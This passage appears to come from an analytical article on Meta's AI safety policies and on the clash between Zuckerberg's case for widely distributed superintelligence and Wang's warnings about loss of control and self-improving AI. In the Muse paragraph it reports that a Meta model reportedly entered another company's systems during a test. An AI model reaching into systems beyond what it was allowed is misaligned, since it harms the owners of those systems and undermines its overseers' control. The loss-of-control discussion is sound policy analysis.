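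The omission is still surprising for October 2026. Collison's two guests were building AI, and two weeks before the episode came out, one of them, Zuckerberg, had joined other AI executives at the White House to discuss it. Libbey's article mentions that the meeting took place amid calls to slow AI development.

The documents from 2025 contain a little more about safety. In his essay "Personal Superintelligence", published a month after he announced the lab, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it open-sourced. Meta also reportedly wanted to hire from Scale AI's safety lab. That could be another sign of concern, but people who are good at testing models for dangerous behaviour are also good at finding other weaknesses, and Meta may have wanted them for that reason.

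Before the phone call, Meta already had a safety policy, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which covered cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would give someone a decisive capability to carry out one of the catastrophes the policy described and Meta could not reduce the risk enough. If the risk was somewhat lower, Meta promised not to release the model. The policy was the closest thing Meta had to a limit that didn't depend on profit. But Meta judged its own models, and the policy applied to the danger of a particular model, so it gave nobody a reason to refuse to buy chips.

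Safety has had a more visible role in decisions about releasing models. Wang cited safety as one reason for keeping Meta's strongest models closed, and the Muse app has separate agents that look for attempts to trick it. These precautions don't cover everything that can go wrong before a release. For example, CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during a test.

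The board's formal duties also emphasize products. According to Meta's proxy statement, the audit and privacy committee oversees compliance in areas such as cybersecurity, generative AI and the well-being of young people. The risk and strategy committee's remit is broad enough to consider whether Meta might lose control of a very capable system, but its listed duties don't mention this possibility. Shareholders' AI proposals in May were about training data and the privacy of chatbot users, not loss of control.

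### Two views of superintelligence

In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg argued that superintelligence should be spread widely. His 2025 essay had contrasted Meta's plan to give it to individuals with the idea of directing it centrally. Wide distribution is attractive because people with capable agents of their own could look after their own interests. If one company or government had the only superintelligent system, everybody else would depend on its goodwill.

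This argument is awkward for Zuckerberg to make because Muse runs on virtual machines in Meta's data centres, Meta chooses how to train the model, and he controls Meta. The objection applies much less to Meta's open-weight models, but those are not its best models.

Wang publicly warned of a different danger in November 2026. He said superintelligence could lead to human disempowerment, in which people lose control over their own future, or even to extinction. He was particularly concerned about AI that improves itself without constraints. Such a system might design a better successor, which then designs a better one still, until the people in charge can no longer check what the systems are doing.

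Spreading such systems widely would not obviously help. It would protect people from a monopoly, but it would also create more systems to supervise, any of which could go wrong. Zuckerberg's side could reply that many competing AIs would keep each other in check, as companies and countries sometimes do. That works only if at least some of the AIs reliably serve their users, and researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that.

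Wang's and Zuckerberg's positions are compatible if Wang is concerned only about unconstrained self-improvement and Zuckerberg wants to distribute only systems that people can control. They would conflict if a safe approach required Meta to slow down. Wang's warning deserves to be taken seriously because it is inconvenient for the head of an AI lab to make, but he cannot commit the company to act on it. Meta does not appear to have backed a ban on superintelligence or on self-improving AI.
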